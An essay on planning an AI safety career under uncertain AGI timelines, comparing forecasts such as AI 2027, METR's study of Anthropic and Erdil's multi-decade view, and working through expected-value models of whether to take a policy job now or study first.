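# Planning an AI safety career when AGI may come soon or late

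## The career choice and the forecasts behind it

AI safety work aims to make advanced AI less likely to cause large-scale harm. The people who do it include technical researchers, civil servants, policy analysts, and staff at nonprofits that test AI models or train newcomers. Anyone who wants to join them has to decide how long to prepare before starting. That decision depends largely on when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do all the intellectual work people do.

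Someone might, in December 2026, have offers of both a junior job in a government AI policy office and a place on a two-year master's course starting in January. If she took the job, she would start work at once. The degree would build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective, and might get her into the same office in 2029 at a level where she drafts policy instead of summarising it. She would get about six years of that more senior work if AGI arrives in 2035, but none before AGI if it arrives in 2028, when she would still be studying.

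A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, and a good one spreads probability over many years instead of naming a single date. People usually choose between plans under this kind of uncertainty by comparing expected values. To calculate a plan's expected value, they multiply the estimated probability of each scenario by the good the plan would do in it, then add the results.

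$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_i p_i \, g_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $g_i$ is the good the plan does if scenario $i$ comes true. A workable set of scenarios has three members: short, medium and long timelines, in which AI has fully automated AI research by about 2027, 2035 or 2045. (Some people argue that the same effort does more good if timelines are short, which is a claim about $g_i$ and not about $p_i$.)

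In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to go from plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If a book that comes too late does no good, the project keeps 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most prominent early forecast, is a story that describes in concrete steps how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In the story, AI agents in mid-2025 are clumsy personal assistants, while coding agents begin to change programming out of public view. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. The scenario then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

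Many news outlets reported this as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to correct that, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely. It falls after the mode here because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier, which gives the distribution a long right tail. Ord describes the scenario as an illustrative early one, which is about right.

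The medians then moved later still. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Progress in 2025 was also slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared each of the scenario's numerical predictions for that year with what happened and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. At 65% of the pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would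 run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as Lifland and Kokotajlo expected. By July 2026, they had more data and had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

From April the revisions went the other way, toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he based on being impressed by a new Claude model and could not have derived from measurements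 alone.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method built on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x for an Automated Coder. The gap to close is then from 1 to 19, which takes

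$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

and that gives May 2028. The starting value matters a lot and nobody knows it well. A METR study had found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x (METR thought selection effects had pulled these down), while an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4x. Starting from 1.2x, the same sum comes out about a year later.

Although the three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, after weighing everything they gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030, while Lifland's extended to October 2070.

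### The METR study of Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading companies, between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for this, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

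They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and grew an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval assumes one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied the analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

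The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased Anthropic models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

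*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its top-level conclusions freely, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore either trust METR's judgement or work from the public benchmark analysis, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

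The AI Futures Project mostly trusted METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated them into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Under their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The earliest previous forecast in the group, Kokotajlo's, had been a 50% chance before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

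They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential fit to staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. They acknowledged writing the update in a hurry, and they had not yet worked out why their earlier model had been inaccurate.

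Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, drew a similar lesson in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argued that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Replies to the November update

Some people took METR's findings seriously but did not share the forecasters' 2027 timeline. The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed the findings in an earlier explainer, then backed away from that endorsement. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that this automation would lead to AI that matches experts in other fields. An AI that can do AI research might still lack the data it needs for those fields, and METR's evidence does not bear on that.

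Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance explains most of the speed-up. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experimental compute, the chips researchers use to try out ideas. In one model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experimental compute at twice its trend level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI assistance. A company also has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

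In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic staff reported that AI sped up their own work by as much as 12x. Tadepalli calculates that even with a 7x speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3x. That probably understates the total speed-up, because the baseline is an older AI model rather than no AI, and Tadepalli also expects the true number to be higher.

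These are good reasons to doubt the 80% attribution. They weaken the case for the 2027 date less, because the straight-line extrapolation needs only the recent pace to continue, whatever caused it. But that pace has to be real and show up outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, while those from the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times too long. METR also measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, so the gap Naam found is serious.

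The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### The longer view

The best-known case for much later dates came from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or 2045, for AI to be able to do all remote work, with a 30% chance of it within 10 years. The forecast was his own rather than the institute's, and he noted that many colleagues expected it much sooner. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett placed themselves at roughly opposite ends of the range of staff views.

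Erdil's argument starts with the roughly $20 trillion a year that workers worldwide earn for jobs they could do remotely. AI that did all of those jobs should bring in revenue on that scale. If Nvidia, the main AI chipmaker, kept growing at a constant rate, its revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. But growth that fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice in real terms since 2000. Any such slowdown would delay the forecast date by a decade or more.

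The slowdown is not obvious so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year as it reached the ten-billion-dollar range. But this is only one company, and its revenue is still far below $20 trillion.

People with short timelines answer the revenue argument by saying that AI will improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips, with each gain speeding up the next, until progress outpaces the old trends. Erdil doubts this "software-only singularity" because a researcher's job is messier than writing code. Experiments need chips and data as well as ideas, and many software improvements work only at large scale, so automated researchers would soon hit a bottleneck. Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind within the decade.

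Erdil's remaining reason is Moravec's paradox, that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the open-ended tasks of AI agents. If that advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get broader, replacing all remote workers will at first take at least as much computing power as the workers' brains use. The world could afford that much computing power in about 20 years on current price trends.

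Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. In late November 2026, after METR's study, the podcaster Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. He put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10–20%, and the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50%. The wording of Erdil's forecasts changed between the two dates, but his median seems to have moved by only five years while his chance of drastic change very soon rose severalfold. The rise in the near-term chance matters more to someone deciding about a two-year degree.

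### Why the dates do not line up

The forecasters disagree partly about timing, with some saying 2027 and others 2040, but they are also predicting different events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland (August 2026) | A company would rather lose its software engineers than AI coding | Medians: November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
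| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil (April 2025) | AI can do all remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord (2026) | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |

The same forecaster can give different dates for different milestones. Besides the 2045 median for remote work, Erdil had a median of 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so anyone who expects a slowdown should plan on later dates even if they accept the rest of the forecast.

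Ord avoids the problem by using forecasts from 2023, when Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all estimated the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped heavily and had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a planner to average the three. His own forecast is just as wide, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

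Even Kokotajlo's forecast was broad when Ord was writing, earlier in 2026. It gave expert-beating AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The expected-value rule uses these probabilities as its $p_i$, and a plan based only on the median year would ignore most of them. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved sharply earlier because of the November evidence, so an average of the three would look different now. Ord's figures predate that evidence too.

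The two forecasts still overlap, though. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think AI that outperforms experts could arrive before 2029, when the policy student would finish her degree, but that it might not. If AI arriving that early would make the degree worthless, as Ord assumed for the book, the degree keeps about 80% of its expected value under Erdil's forecast and less than half under Kokotajlo's.

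## The argument that work aimed at short timelines counts for more

Someone who thinks AGI is probably a decade away can still have good reason to plan as if it were close, if their work would do enough extra good in that case. The expected-value rule weights each scenario by its probability and its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does in it. If short timelines have a 20% chance and later ones 80%, the two deserve equal weight when the same effort does four times as much good in the short case.

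Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists four reasons to expect that extra leverage. Few people are working on the problem yet, the near future is easier to predict, much of the danger may lie in early scenarios, and people can switch from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones more easily than the reverse. Delaney also lists considerations that favour longer timelines, several of which directly counter these reasons.

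### Neglectedness

If AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them contributes a larger share of the work. Most of the world also does not yet take a sudden AI takeoff very seriously, which in Delaney's view gives outsized influence to the people who do. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill add in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and would probably lose some of that access if governments or Chinese companies took the lead later.

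The reply is that resources and skills compound. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10–25% a year. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety in 2027 and the field grows by 20% a year. They would do 100 person-years of work by the end of 2027 and about 2,080 by the end of 2035. Someone whose output never changed would have done 1% of the work by the end of 2027 and 0.43% by the end of 2035, so her share would be 2.3 times as large if AGI came at the earlier date. If her output also grew by 20% a year, her share would be 1% either way. If it grew by 30%, her share would rise to about 1.5% by the end of 2035, which would favour work aimed at longer timelines.

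A person's share of the work is only a rough measure of the good they do, but the calculation shows why the same argument can be right for a senior researcher and wrong for a student. Delaney notes that many people in the field are junior and still improving quickly.

Neglectedness also depends on what other people have chosen to work on. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people working to reduce existential risk already put too much into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans that help if it takes longer. If that is right, the longer plans are the neglected ones. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the community's effort goes towards each timeline, which would help to settle this.

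### Predictability

A planner can make a decent guess at which companies will lead in 2027 and how they will train their models. If AGI instead comes from a different technology after a long slump in AI, it is much less clear what she should do now, and the balance of power between countries is also harder to predict.

One old forecast gives some idea of how far this advantage extends. In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who had run workshops on planning for short timelines, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which includes a story in which AGI arrives by the end of 2027. The technical parts were fairly accurate. The SWE-bench forecast for mid-2025 was too high by about as much as the one in *AI 2027*, but the story also has AI agents handling multi-day coding tasks by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. It also has the US government locking down the AI companies in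 late 2026, with oversight that borders on nationalisation, whereas in November 2026 Jurkovic was still advising people to lobby for federal action, and only if a bad enough incident came first. This is a single story, but it suggests that politics is hard to predict even two years ahead, so the advantage is probably smaller for someone going into policy than for a technical researcher.

However, people who work later will understand the problem better. Taylor and MacAskill point out that some important threats, such as AI-assisted coups, have been publicly analysed in depth only in the last few years. If AGI arrived in 2035 or 2045, science and philosophy would have another eight to eighteen years to progress beforehand.

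Unpredictability also does less harm to people who can postpone their choices. It is a serious problem for someone who must pick a specific research project today that will matter in 2040, but someone who spends the next few years learning skills that many projects need can pick a project later, when she knows more.

### Where the risk lies

Suppose short timelines have a 20% chance and carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, while longer ones have an 80% chance and carry a 5% risk. (These are made-up numbers.) The total risk is

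$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$$

and short timelines hold 60% of it, although they are unlikely. Delaney calls planning on this basis "firefighting". It suits people who think the overall risk is low, because they tend to expect a late AGI to go well and see most of the danger in one that arrives before anybody is ready.

A very pessimistic person may conclude the opposite. If early AGI almost certainly ends in disaster, most work aimed at it will fail, and success is realistic only if AGI comes late. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for counting on the few cards that could still win the hand, and links it to the logistic success curve. In this model, a given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so it changes the probability most when success and failure are about equally likely, and very little when either is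 nearly certain. For a small effort, the drop in risk is proportional to $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the initial risk.

With the numbers above, this gives $0.2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.042$ for short timelines and $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.038$ for longer ones. Short timelines still account for more than half of the risk that extra work could remove, but their share is 53%, compared with 60% of the total risk. If a pessimist puts the risk at 95% in the short case and 60% in the long one, the short case accounts for 28% of the total risk but only 5% of the removable risk. The firefighting argument therefore works for moderate optimists but fails badly for people who think catastrophe is likely.

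### Switching plans later

Evidence about the pace of AI keeps coming in. A person who plans for AGI in 2027 and finds in 2028 that it is still far off has time to make a new plan, but a person who plans for 2040 and sees AGI arriving in 2028 does not.

This reason is weaker for serial work, whose steps must happen in order, so adding people or money cannot speed it up. Delaney's examples are movement building, which depends on exponential growth, and perhaps some international agreements. Taylor and MacAskill add political careers, in which a junior office leads to a more influential one, and building up an AI safety field in China. Delays set this work back considerably. If a movement that grows by 20% a year stopped growing for three years while its members dealt with an emergency, it would be 42% smaller in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

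Some work aimed at short timelines is still useful if AGI takes longer. Taylor and MacAskill observe that such research also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems. Student outreach is a clearer example of work that a community has to start early or lose the chance to do.

### Taylor and MacAskill's test

Most discussion of leverage stops at how much risk a person can remove. Taylor and MacAskill also ask how much the future would be worth if the work succeeded. Their reasoning fits into a short formula:

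$$V = (1 - r)\,W$$

Here $r$ is the probability of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, and $W$ is the expected value of the future if no takeover happens. Takeover impact comes from lowering $r$, and its size is the reduction in $r$ multiplied by $W$. Trajectory impact comes from raising $W$, for example by making an AI-assisted coup less likely, and its size is the increase in $W$ multiplied by $1-r$.

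They compare the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios. To estimate $W$, they assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one. Each author then guesses four probabilities and multiplies them. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on the earlier steps having gone well.

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
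|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures to reflect on values or combine them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
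| **Multiplier as printed** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Multiplier recomputed** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one. He gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets one. Together these make the risk of extreme concentration about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045, Taylor lowers the US coup risk to 7% but raises China's chance of a decisive strategic advantage to 50%. Both authors rate 2035 highest for roughly this reason. Institutions would have more time to prepare than in 2027, and authoritarian governments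 would have less influence than in 2045.

Taylor and MacAskill disagree about the absolute numbers by a factor of about four, but a choice between scenarios depends only on the ratios, which are closer. The future in the 2035 case is worth 1.29 times as much as in the 2027 case on Taylor's printed figures and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to prefer that one. This assumes the two cases are equally likely. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the threshold doubles to about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

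The four factors in Taylor's 2045 column multiply to about 0.16, not the printed 0.14. Correcting this error lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75 but does not affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

A more important weakness is that the 30–50% threshold comes mainly from the rows with the least certain estimates. Between 2027 and 2035, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power improves by a factor of only 1.05 in Taylor's estimates and 1.08 in MacAskill's. The rows on values and reflection together contribute a factor of 1.25 for Taylor and 1.47 for MacAskill. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about reflection.

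Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start work immediately clear the threshold and should focus on short timelines. In the growth example above, someone with constant output had a 2.3 times larger share of the work in the 2027 case, well above the threshold, while someone whose output grew by 30% a year fell far below it.

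Funders should aim closer to 2035. If AGI is close, the field will run short of skilled people before it runs short of money, and tens of billions of dollars would probably be hard to spend usefully in so little time. A slower takeoff might also give funders an extended period in which they could hire as many human-level AI researchers as they could afford.

For people working on the long-run trajectory, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for about 2045. Improvements to $W$ count only if humanity keeps control, and the two expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines. Society will be better prepared, and a slower takeoff leaves more time to use weaker, trusted AI to supervise stronger AI. With the made-up takeover risks of 30% for early AGI and 5% for late AGI, the same improvement is worth $0.95/0.70$, or about 1.36, times as much in the later case. However, today's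 models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to make safe, which would lower the risk on short timelines. Taylor and MacAskill could not tell whether $W$ itself is easier to raise on short or long timelines.

Forethought published this as a rough research note. Its authors at first expected the future to be worth more the later AGI arrives, but became unsure when they took China's growing influence into account. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They consider the need to count the value of the future more important than their figures. That seems right. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also smaller than the disagreement about probabilities, since Erdil and Kokotajlo differ by a factor of at least 2.5 on the chance of AI that beats experts before 2029.

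### Jurkovic's one-year plan

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), published shortly after METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, uses the argument to give practical advice. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence was "perhaps" early 2028 if nobody slows development. By then, the leading company may not have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of the cases where alignment is unsolved, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or "aggressive pacing" (deliberately slower development) within the next 6 to 12 months.

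Jurkovic believes that most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans that cannot pay off that fast, and should switch to one of three others:

- pressing AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that imposes a slowdown
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if the next six months bring an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models

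Jurkovic thinks technical people outside the companies should lay the groundwork for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. They should also investigate incidents for evidence of misalignment and hidden capabilities. People inside the companies should give these outsiders access and staff time. Jurkovic also wants some people to work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does arrive soon.

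The plan depends heavily on METR's findings. Jurkovic cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that *AI 2027* does not reach the current speed-up from AI-assisted research until around March 2027, and concludes that real progress in AI research is ahead of the scenario. That holds for AI research at most, since overall progress was still behind the scenario in July, and Tadepalli's doubts about the cause of the speed-up apply here too. Jurkovic is not alone in taking short timelines seriously, though. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has also called for a pause.

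Moses (2026) published a practical response to the California proposal within days, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and was surprised by Jurkovic's figure of only 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation in the state. One more person would increase that workforce by almost 7%, so the problem is very neglected. But California bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would come too late for a 12-month deadline. Faster action would require an urgency clause with a two-thirds vote, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

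Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in September to speed up the state's AI audit laws. It gave agencies about two months to make recommendations on matters such as emergency shutdown and embedded auditors. An order can evidently move quickly, but this one asked for recommendations and did not slow anybody down. Moses thinks new bills could still pass in time, but that it would be much harder.

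A commenter on Jurkovic's 2024 post objected more broadly that if AGI is so close, the outcome is surely settled already, or one person can shift it by 0.1% at most. Jurkovic replied that a close AGI may make the problem less tractable but also makes it more neglected, because each newcomer adds more to the total effort. This reply is incomplete, since a larger share of an effort that cannot succeed still achieves nothing. But a 0.1-point cut in the risk of extinction would save about eight million lives in expectation, so even the commenter's upper limit would be a strong reason to act. It is doubtful that a newcomer could get anywhere near that limit. Jurkovic's post left the AI safety community off its list of important players, because outsiders without money, contacts or reputation would have little leverage.

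That post also told readers to "speedrun everything", for instance by applying directly to an AGI company instead of first spending a year elsewhere to gain credentials. Jurkovic's median for AGI has since moved away from 2027 and back. Someone who ignored the advice and began a two-year master's in January 2025 would be finishing about now, with roughly a year left before AGI on Jurkovic's current forecast. Holly Elmore's *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) argues that a plan is probably too finicky to be worth working on if every change in the forecasts matters to it.

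The early-2028 date also assumes that nobody slows development, but Jurkovic wants people to slow it. In the comments on the 2024 post, Jurkovic gave a median of mid-2029 for superintelligence, about 18 months after AGI, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. If Jurkovic's campaign succeeded, a student who had chosen a two-year course would have more time to use her degree.

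## Putting numbers on a choice: a job now or a degree first

To apply general advice about leverage to her own choice, a person needs estimates for her own options. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety training programme MATS, proposed a quick way to make them. She writes down how likely she thinks AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan she would follow if she were certain of each date. Next she estimates how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe if its date turned out to be right. She multiplies each estimate by the probability of that date and works towards the plan with the highest result, called the argmax.

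Kidd worried about newcomers who become convinced of short timelines and drop everything for research that might be useful immediately, but who lack the skills to contribute much. He suspected that most people with no research experience should have different plans for different dates, because training such as a PhD in a top lab would make them much better at some kinds of research. He wrote the post in half an hour, about four years before 2027, and told a commenter that other dates would work just as well. Anyone doing the exercise in December 2026 should probably choose a slightly later first date.

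Taken literally, the exercise counts the good each plan does only in its own scenario. These made-up numbers show why that matters:

| Plan made for AGI in | Good done if AGI comes in 2027 (30% likely) | Good done if 2032 (40%) | Good done if 2042 (30%) | Kidd's score | Full expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 2032 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2042 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

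Kidd's rule favors the 2032 plan. But work that starts immediately is often still useful later, and if we also count that later value, the 2027 plan is better.

Kidd partly allows for this with the "~" in his title. He suggests that people who are risk averse about their impact blend their three plans, for instance by choosing short-timeline research that also prepares them for longer projects. They could also set a minimum impact for the case where AGI comes in 2027. The table shows that blending can also make sense for people who aren't risk averse, because a plan that does some good in every scenario can have the highest expected value.

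Several commenters on Kidd's post objected that real plans change with events. One proposed comparing policies instead, such as following a short-timeline plan until 2027 and switching if AGI has not arrived by then. Suppose someone does this with the plans in the table, and starting the 2032 plan late lowers her score by one point if AGI comes in 2032. She would score 4, 4 and 3 in the three scenarios, for an expected value of 3.7, higher than that of any fixed plan.

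Another commenter pointed out that a person who imagines being certain of a date will see no value in learning about timelines or her own abilities. An internship that shows whether she is any good at research would therefore score too low in Kidd's exercise, even though it might save her from five years on the wrong PhD. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but that helps much less if their current plan gives them little new evidence.

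### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) works through a choice very similar to the policy student's. The post appeared in June on the blog of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. In Levin's example, a student spends 2027 and 2028 on a master's in public policy, then has 40% more impact per year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. This advantage lasts until the end of 2036, by which time the rest of her CV matters more. Levin otherwise holds her yearly impact constant and counts nothing she does while studying.

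Levin starts with a method he thinks people find tempting: treating a median date as a deadline. If the median for transformative AI is the end of 2033, the job gives her seven years of work before then. The degree leaves her five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven, so the options tie.

He then replaces the single date with a probability distribution, in four-year blocks that roughly match US presidential terms, and the degree barely wins. This result depends a lot on the distribution. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the degree costs her two years of impact and gains her nothing. If it arrives after 2036, she comes out ahead by 1.2 years' worth. Under the forecast from Kokotajlo that Ord used earlier in 2026, the degree would lose by about 4.8 to 5.1. (This assumes that AI arrives, on average, halfway through each block.)

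In both calculations so far, her work has no value once AI reaches the milestone. But people will make many important decisions about AI after that, including how to use its abilities if they avoid the worst risks, and they have probably made some already. Levin's next change is therefore to ask what share of the important decisions will fall in each period, which he calls decision importance. He suggested a version of this in April 2025, in a reply to *Enough about AI timelines*, where he asked how many of the key decisions the current US administration would make.

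Levin takes the share of importance for each period from Ryan Greenblatt. By Levin's account, Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. The decisions come noticeably later, with 40% of their importance after 2036. With these shares, the degree again comes out ahead, and Levin says more decisively than before. Work in 2027 and 2028 is the least likely to come too late, but later years matter more.

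Finally, Levin multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage, which is higher for early work because he considers it more neglected and easier to target. He uses 3 for decisions before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and one third for anything later, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting | Yearly impact with job | Yearly impact with degree |
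|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | same for both | same for both |

The degree is now the worse choice, because the student would miss the period with the largest share. Levin compares this to firefighting, where it is better to reach the fire at once "with a less powerful hose".

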